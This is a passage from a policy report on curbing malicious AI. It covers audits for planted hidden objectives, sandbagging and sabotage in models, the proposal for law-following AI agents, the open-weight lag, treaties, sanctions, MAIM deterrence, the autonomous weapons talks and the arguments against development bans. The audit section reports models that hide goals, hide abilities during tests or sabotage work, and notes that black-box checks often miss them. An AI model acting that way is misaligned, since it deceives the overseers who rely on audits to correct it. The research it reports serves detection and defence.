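Developers can also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, requires its models to comply with applicable laws. Without published rules, a customer who notices that a model favours one politician cannot tell whether someone tampered with it or the company intended it. Publishing the rules lets employees report any departure from them and auditors test for it.

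### Whether auditors find what someone has planted

Researchers test auditors by planting an objective in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is. In a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues. Those three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only use the model much as a customer would.

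Four teams is a small sample, and people cannot play the same game twice. Researchers have therefore built AI agents to act as auditors, since the agents can start afresh each time. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), a single agent found the hidden goal from the Marks study in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data was one of the main factors in the agents' success.

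Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing agents on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Agents that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. On the hardest group of models, the average across tools was 22.2%. These figures overstate how useful the agents would be in a real audit, because an agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right, while a real auditor would have to decide which of the ten to act on.

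*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports the most direct test of auditing for a hidden loyalty. Questioning the finished model revealed almost nothing unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured, but checking the training data exposed the tampering.

Auditors can also wrongly flag models that aren't hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors received five models, two of which hid their abilities during tests. After a combined 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three that weren't hiding abilities. With more access and another 80 hours, they classified two correctly. If audits are this unreliable, a company can plausibly dismiss a correct finding as another mistake.

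A test at Anthropic went much better, though the task was easier. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to hide it. A human researcher working from an AI agent's records identified all three within two hours and cleared two harmless models. The agent's own summaries and scores identified only one saboteur, because the evidence on the other two was lost among thousands of conversations. Companies that replace human auditors entirely may therefore miss evidence in their own records.

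Together, the experiments give little support for a law that has outsiders test only the finished model. Auditors do better when they can also see how the company made it, which requires the company to keep training records that no single person can alter. Even an unreliable audit may deter some builders. A 42% chance of discovery would probably deter a well-paid engineer, though it might not deter someone who hopes to take over a country.

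### AI that refuses unlawful orders

All the mechanisms described so far rely on people to notice and object, but AI agents may take over much of the work that conspirators now need people to do. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that agents themselves act as a check by serving their users only within the law and refusing illegal orders, whoever gives them. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves the user's interests.

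In one imagined case, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a military team of AI agents to kill her opponent, and the agents hack his campaign bus and drive it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused such an order or told somebody about it, and law-following agents would also refuse.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that today's language models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language, though imperfectly, so programmers may not have to translate laws into computer code, which earlier scholars doubted they could do. Their proposal would require anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting, especially in government, to show beforehand that it follows the law. Lawsuits after the fact are a weak safeguard in government because legal immunity often protects officials and the state.

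They leave open exactly which laws an agent should follow, but prioritize the central parts of criminal and constitutional law. An order to monitor a protest movement is a harder case than an order to murder a rival, because government lawyers may say the monitoring is lawful and the courts may take years to decide. An agent that refused every doubtful order would be of little use to an honest government, but if it accepted its user's legal opinion, it would offer little protection against a dishonest government.

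The proposal is weak against malicious builders, who will not install the legal constraints it requires. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a healthy demand for henchmen, agents without those constraints, if they are sold, because to the user every legal constraint is "a tax on the principal's goals". They suggest technical measures to keep henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure, but these would not affect a fraudster who runs a small model at home. The requirement makes most sense for an army or ministry, where a legislature can control what officials buy. Even there, somebody has to check that an agent that behaves lawfully has no hidden loyalty, and audits for this are still unreliable.

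### Open-weight models and how long gatekeeping lasts

The main objection to all these checks is that a builder can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model and altering it on his own computer, without a grant, a licence, a cloud account or a colleague. Most criminal builders already adapt existing models, so what they can make depends on how good the freely available ones are.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released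 the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps:

| Measure | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Combined index, best open model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Combined index, best American open model (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI, a research group) | 4 months |
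| Cyber skills (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*) | 6 to 7 months |

The cyber figure is more informative about malicious AI than the general ones, which also reflect abilities that attackers don't need, such as writing poetry. None of these measures covers designing pathogens or producing abuse imagery, where the gap could be different. For abuse imagery there may be no useful gap, since offenders already make realistic pictures with models they can run at home.

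If the current pattern holds, gatekeepers at the closed developers can control access to a new ability for roughly three to seven months after its public release. They have longer if the developer delays the release, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. Because closed developers keep their lead as the technology advances, the newest abilities are always under some control, but none stays under control for long.

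In a few months, software companies can use a new model to find and fix many flaws in their products before criminals have an equally good one, but legislatures can rarely pass a law. Even the 60 days that Texas gives violators to correct their conduct would take up nearly two-thirds of a 93-day lead. A slow licensing agency could shorten the lead further by delaying licensed developers while unlicensed ones abroad kept working.

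Governments could try to restrict access to open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. An American ban would not have stopped the Chinese company Moonshot from releasing the current leading open-weight model. It would also have seriously harmed honest users, such as the farmers in East Africa who, according to Mozilla, diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

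Some points of control remain after a model's weights are public. For example, anyone selling an adapted model needs a website and a way to take payment. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the image-model sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. By July, the news site 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Physical controls, such as those on the suppliers a poisoner needs, are harder to get around.

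The open-weight objection is much weaker for hidden loyalties. Anyone can train a downloaded model to obey them, but they gain little power unless other people rely on it. To influence an army or a government, they have to get the altered model into a product that institution trusts. They usually have to go through a developer or supplier, where shared authority, protected employees and auditors can stop them.

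## Treaties, economic sanctions and threats between states

Governments are among the most likely builders of malicious AI, and a government rarely prosecutes its own agencies for work it ordered. Governments also shelter private builders. Russia's constitution, for instance, forbids extraditing Russian citizens, so a programmer in Moscow who sells chatbots to fraudsters can ignore a British arrest warrant as long as he stays in Russia.

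In December 2024 the US Treasury accused the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation with ties to Russian military intelligence, of using generative AI to make disinformation about the American election. The Treasury said Russian military intelligence helped pay for a server on which the organisation ran its own AI tools, so that foreign hosting companies could not cut it off.

An American prosecutor can do very little about malicious AI being developed on a server in Moscow. But governments can try to ban such work by treaty, cut the developers off from money and technology, or threaten to wreck the project.

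### A ban modelled on chemical weapons

Bradley Alaniz, a retired US Navy commander, and the biophysicist Jed Macosko called for a treaty against malicious AI in Mind Matters' *What Can We Learn from History About Stopping AI Warfare?* They want states to agree to a ban like the one on chemical weapons, but before a catastrophe rather than after one.

In the main example, a country that makes much of the world's AI-enabled equipment builds a "master switch" into its exports. Just before invading a neighbour, it could make cars abroad accelerate to full speed and lock their steering and brakes. The switch would be a hidden loyalty to a state, and the importing countries' criminal laws would do little to deter a government already planning a war.

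Alaniz and Macosko think states have mostly kept their promises about weapons of mass destruction but often broken others, such as those on landmines. They therefore want governments to agree first that some kinds of AI are weapons of mass destruction. They propose starting with an international meeting of experts, modeled on the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set safety rules for genetic engineering.

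The category of weapons of mass destruction fits some malicious AI much better than the rest. A switch that crashes millions of cars could well qualify, but an abuse-image generator could not. AI that tempts people into adultery or addiction, another of their examples, would be very hard to define in a treaty, let alone to put in the same class as nerve gas.

The Asilomar model would also be harder to apply to AI. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, points out that almost all the biologists at Asilomar worked for public institutions, and that one event could bring together most of the world's leading researchers in the field. AI researchers are much more scattered and competitive, so nobody could be as confident that they would all respect a rule.

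### Two treaties, one with inspectors

The chemical and biological weapons treaties both ban materials based on their intended use, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, must declare their stocks and relevant factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to check. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

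Some members cheated. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The organisation's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. Britain accused Russia of using the nerve agent Novichok to poison a former spy in Salisbury in March 2018, about five months after Russia said it had destroyed its last declared stocks. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

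The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official custodians along with the United States and Britain, secretly expanded its germ weapons programme at about the same time. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a leak from the laboratory but could not prove it. They learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. States spent years negotiating a system of inspections for biological weapons,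 but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets.

Without inspectors, honest states also have no way to reassure suspicious ones. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed the Americans had a secret programme too until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

Inspection probably explains part, but not all, of the difference between the treaties. Soviet chemists secretly developed the Novichok agents while their diplomats were negotiating the chemical treaty, and inspectors never saw the Russian stocks that the Salisbury poison presumably came from. Inspectors could still verify the destruction of a huge declared chemical arsenal, and investigators could establish who had used gas in Syria, whereas nobody had the authority to inspect a Soviet germ factory.

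Compliance with an AI treaty would be easiest to check at the largest projects. A data centre that uses hundreds of megawatts of electricity is hard to hide, and inspectors could find out how many chips it contains, though they would have more trouble learning what the chips were doing. One chip can adapt a small model in less than half an hour, so inspectors would not find a government office that was tuning a model to produce propaganda or abuse. The master switch falls between these cases. Its builder has to deliver the product to the victims, who can take their time examining it, but auditors still often fail to find what someone has hidden in a model.

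### An international agency for AI

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, compares AI with nuclear energy. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that a single international body control everything atomic, from raw materials to power stations. The Soviet Union distrusted their motives and refused. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed instead that countries share peaceful nuclear technology widely, and that those receiving it promise not to seek the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work in 1957, helps spread the technology and checks that countries use it only for peaceful purposes.

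Chesterman imagines an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would make a similar bargain. It would help countries share the benefits of AI and enforce a few global "red lines", most obviously against weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain. Industry standards would manage most other risks, because companies can revise them faster than legislatures write laws. He does not expect companies to respect the red lines voluntarily, and he leaves most enforcement to states, coordinated by the agency.

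The nuclear bargain worked partly because countries without reactors needed foreign help to build them, which gave them a reason to let inspectors in. AI is much easier to obtain, since anyone can download a good open-weight model for free. To get the same leverage, an AI agency would have to offer something scarcer, such as advanced chips or early access to the best closed models, and the countries and companies that control these would have to share some of them.

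### Non-proliferation and norms of use

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, looked for arrangements that have worked for powerful military technologies. They found only one multilateral arrangement with a strong precedent, which they call NPT+ after the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under NPT+, states that have the technology keep others from getting it, and everyone observes norms about its use. Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

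More ambitious schemes have a much worse record. Emery‑Xu and colleagues found no clear case of great powers agreeing to hold back a potent new weapon without having a substitute for it. The biological weapons treaty fits this pattern. When President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, the United States still had thousands of nuclear warheads. A military that gave up AI for planning attacks or breaking into networks would have no comparable substitute.

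AI might also be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Only specialists handle nuclear materials, whereas billions of people use AI, and a thief can copy a model onto an ordinary device. Emery‑Xu and colleagues discuss letting people use advanced models only through an interface the developer controls. They note that governments would have to arrange this before the models spread, and many capable models have now spread.

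Hardware offers the best opportunity for control, because software and data are easy to copy, while the supply chain for computing power has several chokepoints. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments that control a chokepoint can slow a hostile state that wants to train a large model from scratch, but they can't slow a criminal who runs a downloaded model on one graphics card.

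Verification creates a further problem for military AI. A cyberweapon usually depends on a flaw that its target does not know about, so a state that shows the weapon to inspectors may make it useless, whereas shells are just as destructive after inspectors have counted them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues add that nuclear inspectors mostly check regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted such intrusive monitoring.

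They also consider an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced AI. This would need less intrusive monitoring, but states would lose some sovereignty. They conclude that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible.

NPT+ would mainly keep dangerous AI systems away from smaller states, terrorists and criminals. The great powers' own agencies could still build them, and only norms would restrain how they used them. Such norms have held well for nuclear weapons, partly because a nuclear attack is obvious and the attacker can usually be identified. But the victims of an AI propaganda campaign or a secretly disloyal model may not even know they have been attacked.

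### What sanctions did to spyware makers

Governments can also act against a foreign maker of malicious AI without the consent of the maker's home government. The closest precedent is commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for breaking into phones. Researchers have repeatedly found it on the phones of journalists, dissidents and opposition politicians, although the makers say their customers use it against terrorists and serious criminals.

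In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the spyware Pegasus, on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to sell technology to NSO, and the department said it would normally refuse one. The listing frightened lenders and buyers, although it did not freeze NSO's money or forbid anyone to buy its products. The rating agency Moody's warned that month that NSO might default on about $500 million of debt. The American defence company L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology in 2022 after the White House objected. In August 2022 NSO cut about 100 jobs and its chief executive stepped down.

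NSO survived all this. In October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it, and David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, became its executive chairman soon afterwards. At the end of 2025 it was still on the list and lobbying to be removed.

The United States treated Intellexa, a group of companies in several European countries that sold the spyware Predator, more harshly. It put four of the companies on the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury added financial sanctions, which freeze a target's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. By that September the Treasury had sanctioned seven people, including the founder, Tal Dilian.

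The sanctions disrupted Intellexa but did not close it. In September 2024 the security firm Recorded Future reported that the servers for Intellexa's Predator spyware, which had gone quiet after the sanctions and a series of public exposures, were active again, with changes that made customers harder to identify. In June 2025 the firm linked Predator to a previously unreported customer in Mozambique. That December Google said Intellexa was still obtaining and using software flaws unknown to the programs' makers, 15 of them since 2021.

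On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven people, saying that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. That was reasonable if they had, because sanctions give people little reason to change their behaviour if they can never be lifted. But the Treasury did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge it.

An earlier delisting followed much clearer reforms. The Canadian company Sandvine sold equipment for inspecting internet traffic, which the Egyptian government had used to block news sites and target people with spyware. The Commerce Department listed Sandvine in February 2024 and removed it that October. By then, according to the department, the company had left 32 countries and was leaving 24 more. Unlike Intellexa, Sandvine had a large legitimate business to protect.

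The wider market did not obviously shrink. In a 2025 study, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, counted 31 American investors in the spyware companies it tracked, 20 of whom it had not identified the year before. Some of the increase may come from better counting. Still, if US sanctions do not deter American investors, they are probably even less likely to deter investors elsewhere.

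Sanctions are mostly less effective against makers of malicious AI than against spyware companies. NSO had lenders, a payroll and government customers who could read press coverage of it, while the seller of a criminal chatbot may have only a false name and a cryptocurrency wallet. The Treasury can instead sanction the businesses that such a seller relies on. In July 2025, for example, it sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to ransomware gangs. It also sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, but that organisation works for Russian military intelligence and presumably had little money in the United States to freeze.

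Sanctions should therefore work best against a registered company that sells hidden loyalties or repression tools to foreign governments and wants respectable investors. Such a company closely resembles NSO, which lost several years and a great deal of money.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

If a state tries to build AI powerful enough to dominate every other country, its rivals may find a treaty too slow and sanctions too weak, but they could still sabotage the project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that fear of such sabotage could deter rival powers from trying. They called this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

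Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that spots a threatening AI project can respond in steps. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, move on to open attacks on the project's power supply, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from starting such a project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang deny advocating attacks on other countries. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist anyway, much as Cold War strategists described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. They also suggest ways to make that situation more stable. Governments could build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and prepare cyberattacks so that they would not need missiles. They could also make clear which projects they would tolerate.

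The name suggests a close parallel with nuclear deterrence, but the two threats work differently. A nuclear power deters by punishment: it cannot stop the enemy's missiles, so it promises to destroy the enemy's cities in return. MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because the saboteur promises that the project will fail. The threat therefore has to be very reliable when the prize is enormous. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 20% chance of success if nobody interferes, and that its government values world dominance at $10 trillion. The expected gain is $2 trillion. If rivals can stop the project with probability *s*, the attempt stops being worthwhile when

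(1 − s) × $2 trillion < $100 billion

which requires *s* to be above 95%. These are invented figures, but few cyberattacks offer that kind of certainty. The Stuxnet worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran had replaced them within about a year.

Detecting a bid for dominance is also harder than detecting a missile launch, because the project may use the same chips and buildings as a company training an ordinary chatbot. Suppose 5% of a rival's large projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies raise the alarm over 80% of these but also over 10% of the harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is correct is

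(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

so a state that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project seven times out of ten.

Even if their spies could see everything, governments would need a red line that both sides understood. The United States and the Soviet Union could each recognise a nuclear strike, but AI improves gradually, and nobody has agreed which improvement should trigger an attack. A state that draws the line too early threatens its rival's ordinary industry, but if it waits too long, the AI may already be able to defend itself or help its owner retaliate.

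*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as one promising alternative to a race to build human-level AI, but warns that it could lead to military escalation. Developers will also try to protect themselves. If they become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes are the only credible threat left, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable. The paper also finds it implausible that deterrence could permanently stop progress in AI, though it might slow the most advanced projects for a while.

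Slowing the AI race could still be valuable if governments used the time to negotiate. But attacks can make the target more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded his nuclear weapons programme and hid it better. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This does nothing to deter the development of the small systems that make up most malicious AI so far, because no government will risk a war to shut down a server that produces propaganda.

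### The autonomous weapons talks

The longest-running attempt to restrict military AI by treaty concerns lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons, like other military systems, do not fit the definition of malicious AI neatly, but the talks show how much outside restriction states will accept on AI they want for themselves.

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was the last good chance that year to start negotiating them.

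In October, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days in both 2027 and 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his detailed reports on the talks come from one side of the argument.

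The day before the conference, Løvold (2026) reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* that diplomats expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. On the Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist, a legal news service, describes these states more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

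The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing international humanitarian law, the rules on conduct in war, already covers these weapons, and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Most other governments replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind.

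The supporters of a treaty spent the last two days giving ground. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text:

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or alternatively "consider and formulate", a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
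| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

According to Løvold, delegates said informally that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, as confirming that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

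Under the final mandate, a group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group must proceed by consensus, and states will wait until the drafting is over to decide whether the instrument will be binding. Thöni hopes the experts will distinguish weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that are lawful but need regulation.

Switzerland's foreign ministry defended the outcome of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons as "a significant step forward" in a press release reproduced in intlawch's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). According to Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026), the ministry said that progress was still possible despite geopolitical tensions, and that the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a binding instrument unattainable.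 It also acknowledged that the main work was still to come.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) disagreed. It regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and again called for rules that keep meaningful human control over the use of force. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said more bluntly that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

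Every major military power has at least agreed to draft an instrument, and a treaty without those powers would not bind the states most able to build the weapons. But the drafting could end with a text that merely restates existing law, because the United States and Russia can each veto anything stronger in 2028, as they did in 2026. Activists cited by ABC News say that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike targets independently, so the delay may well matter.

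The treaty's supporters could negotiate outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Campaigners and friendly governments did this with landmines in the 1990s after talks under the same convention disappointed them. More than 160 countries eventually joined the resulting 1997 ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, five countries that border Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to withdraw from the ban, saying that they could not give up a weapon that Russia was free to use against them.

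## The case against new prohibitions on development

Critics of new prohibitions on AI development point out that the harmful acts are already illegal. Fraud, hacking, blackmail and murder are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. Existing law also covers many suppliers. In the United States, for example, a seller who knowingly helps a customer commit fraud can be guilty of aiding it. The critics conclude that the law should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone.

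Laws about conduct are easier to write than bans on development. A court trying a fraud case doesn't have to define superintelligence, and a fraud statute doesn't go out of date when developers change their methods. The prosecutor can show the jury a victim and a loss instead of guessing what a model might do.

The critics also argue that bans mostly affect the wrong people. Honest companies respond to a new statute by dropping borderline projects, while criminals who already risk prison carry on. Suppose a field has 1,000 honest researchers and 20 malicious builders, and a ban drives out 5% of the honest ones and 10% of the malicious ones. The field loses 50 honest researchers and two malicious builders, so the ban is worthwhile only if stopping one malicious builder does more good than keeping 25 honest researchers. In computer security, where honest researchers find flaws before criminals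 do, such a ban could do more harm than good. A ban on abuse-image generators would be well worthwhile, because hardly any honest person builds them.

Legislatures have long banned tools that few honest people need. Since 1968, American federal law has forbidden making or possessing devices "primarily useful" for secret eavesdropping. It also forbids possessing plates for forging money. The claim that the law should not ban any tool is therefore too strong, although it is reasonable for general-purpose models.

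A law that covered only the use of AI would also miss harm that occurs earlier. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point to badly designed company experiments that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies were still developing or testing the models and had not released them. These were accidents, but a hidden loyalty would also enter a model during development, perhaps years before anyone used it.

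### Thierer's objections

Thierer (2023), of the free-market think tank R Street Institute, details the critics' view in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*. He defends "permissionless innovation", a general freedom to develop new technology, as the alternative to the precautionary principle, which restricts a technology until a regulator approves it.

Thierer calls bans and pauses futile because many countries would not agree to them while their rivals advanced, and terrorists would ignore them. Enforcing a ban worldwide would also require mass surveillance. The basic science behind good and bad robots is largely the same, so officials would have to monitor all projects in real time and judge every possible use. Researchers who feared exposing their trade secrets or annoying the officials might then abandon useful work, including work that makes technology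 safer.

Thierer also recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that human life might end within the century unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. No such government emerged, and humanity survived. This shows that brilliant people can be too pessimistic, but luck and arms control may have helped. Thierer admits that nobody can tell how much treaties limited nuclear weapons and how much the weapons' enormous cost did. Cost would hold back software much less, which makes a ban on AI harder to enforce but also makes going without one more dangerous.

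Thierer's position is less absolute than his language about futility suggests. He accepts precautionary rules where harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and thinks killer robots may need some. He also sees merit in restricting key materials and in making it more likely that "evildoers" get caught. He mainly opposes global bans and surveillance. A narrow offence of building abuse-image generators might well meet his test for precautionary rules, since the harm is tangible and immediate.

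### Power over research

Vague offences give officials power over people who have done nothing wrong. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, for example, would forbid systems that can "greatly accelerate" AI research. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in research. Reason notes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly". The company's engineers would have to guess whether their work was legal, and could go to prison if they were wrong.

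An official who disliked a company could exploit this uncertainty without bringing a case, because few executives would risk a criminal trial to find out how a court would interpret an adverb. The fear is plausible, since a federal judge found that one of the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman, calls the bill an unprecedented expansion of government power over technology and speech.

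Some people who want strong regulation also oppose the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but he says a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

### The dispute over state laws

The distinction between development and use has also shaped the debate over whether Congress or the states should regulate AI. In his September 2025 testimony (*Adam Thierer Testimony*), Thierer asked Congress to override state rules on the most advanced models while letting states punish harmful uses under their general laws. He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country. As an article in the legal magazine Lawfare explains, developers do not train a separate version of their leading models for each state, so one state's rule on training may change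 the product nationwide.

Richards, a law professor, told the House Judiciary Committee in 2025 that states should keep experimenting while AI is young. He argued that regulation can help innovation by giving consumers a reason to trust new products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that when Congress has overridden state laws, it has typically replaced them with a federal rule. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate without also regulating private conduct. A proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws included no federal rule to replace them, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

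In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In a policy framework released in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a single national standard in place of "fifty discordant ones", as eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy* reports. It also warned against vague standards and open-ended liability, according to Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out,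 and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law.

Congress has not settled the matter either. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The narrower FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any rules that protect people more than the federal ones.

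According to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Trump can veto their bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light regulation. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) also want Congress rather than the states to act, but decisively, because AI is central to national security.

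The FRONTIER Act may matter less for malicious builders than for careful companies. Texas's ban on developing AI for harmful purposes seems to fall outside the Act's three areas, so it would probably survive. The Act would directly affect California's SB 53, which has rules on risk transparency and incident reporting.

### Code as protected speech

Some critics argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, also protects software. Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley. Export law treated strong encryption as a munition, so officials told him that he needed an arms exporter's licence to publish the program, and he sued in 1995.

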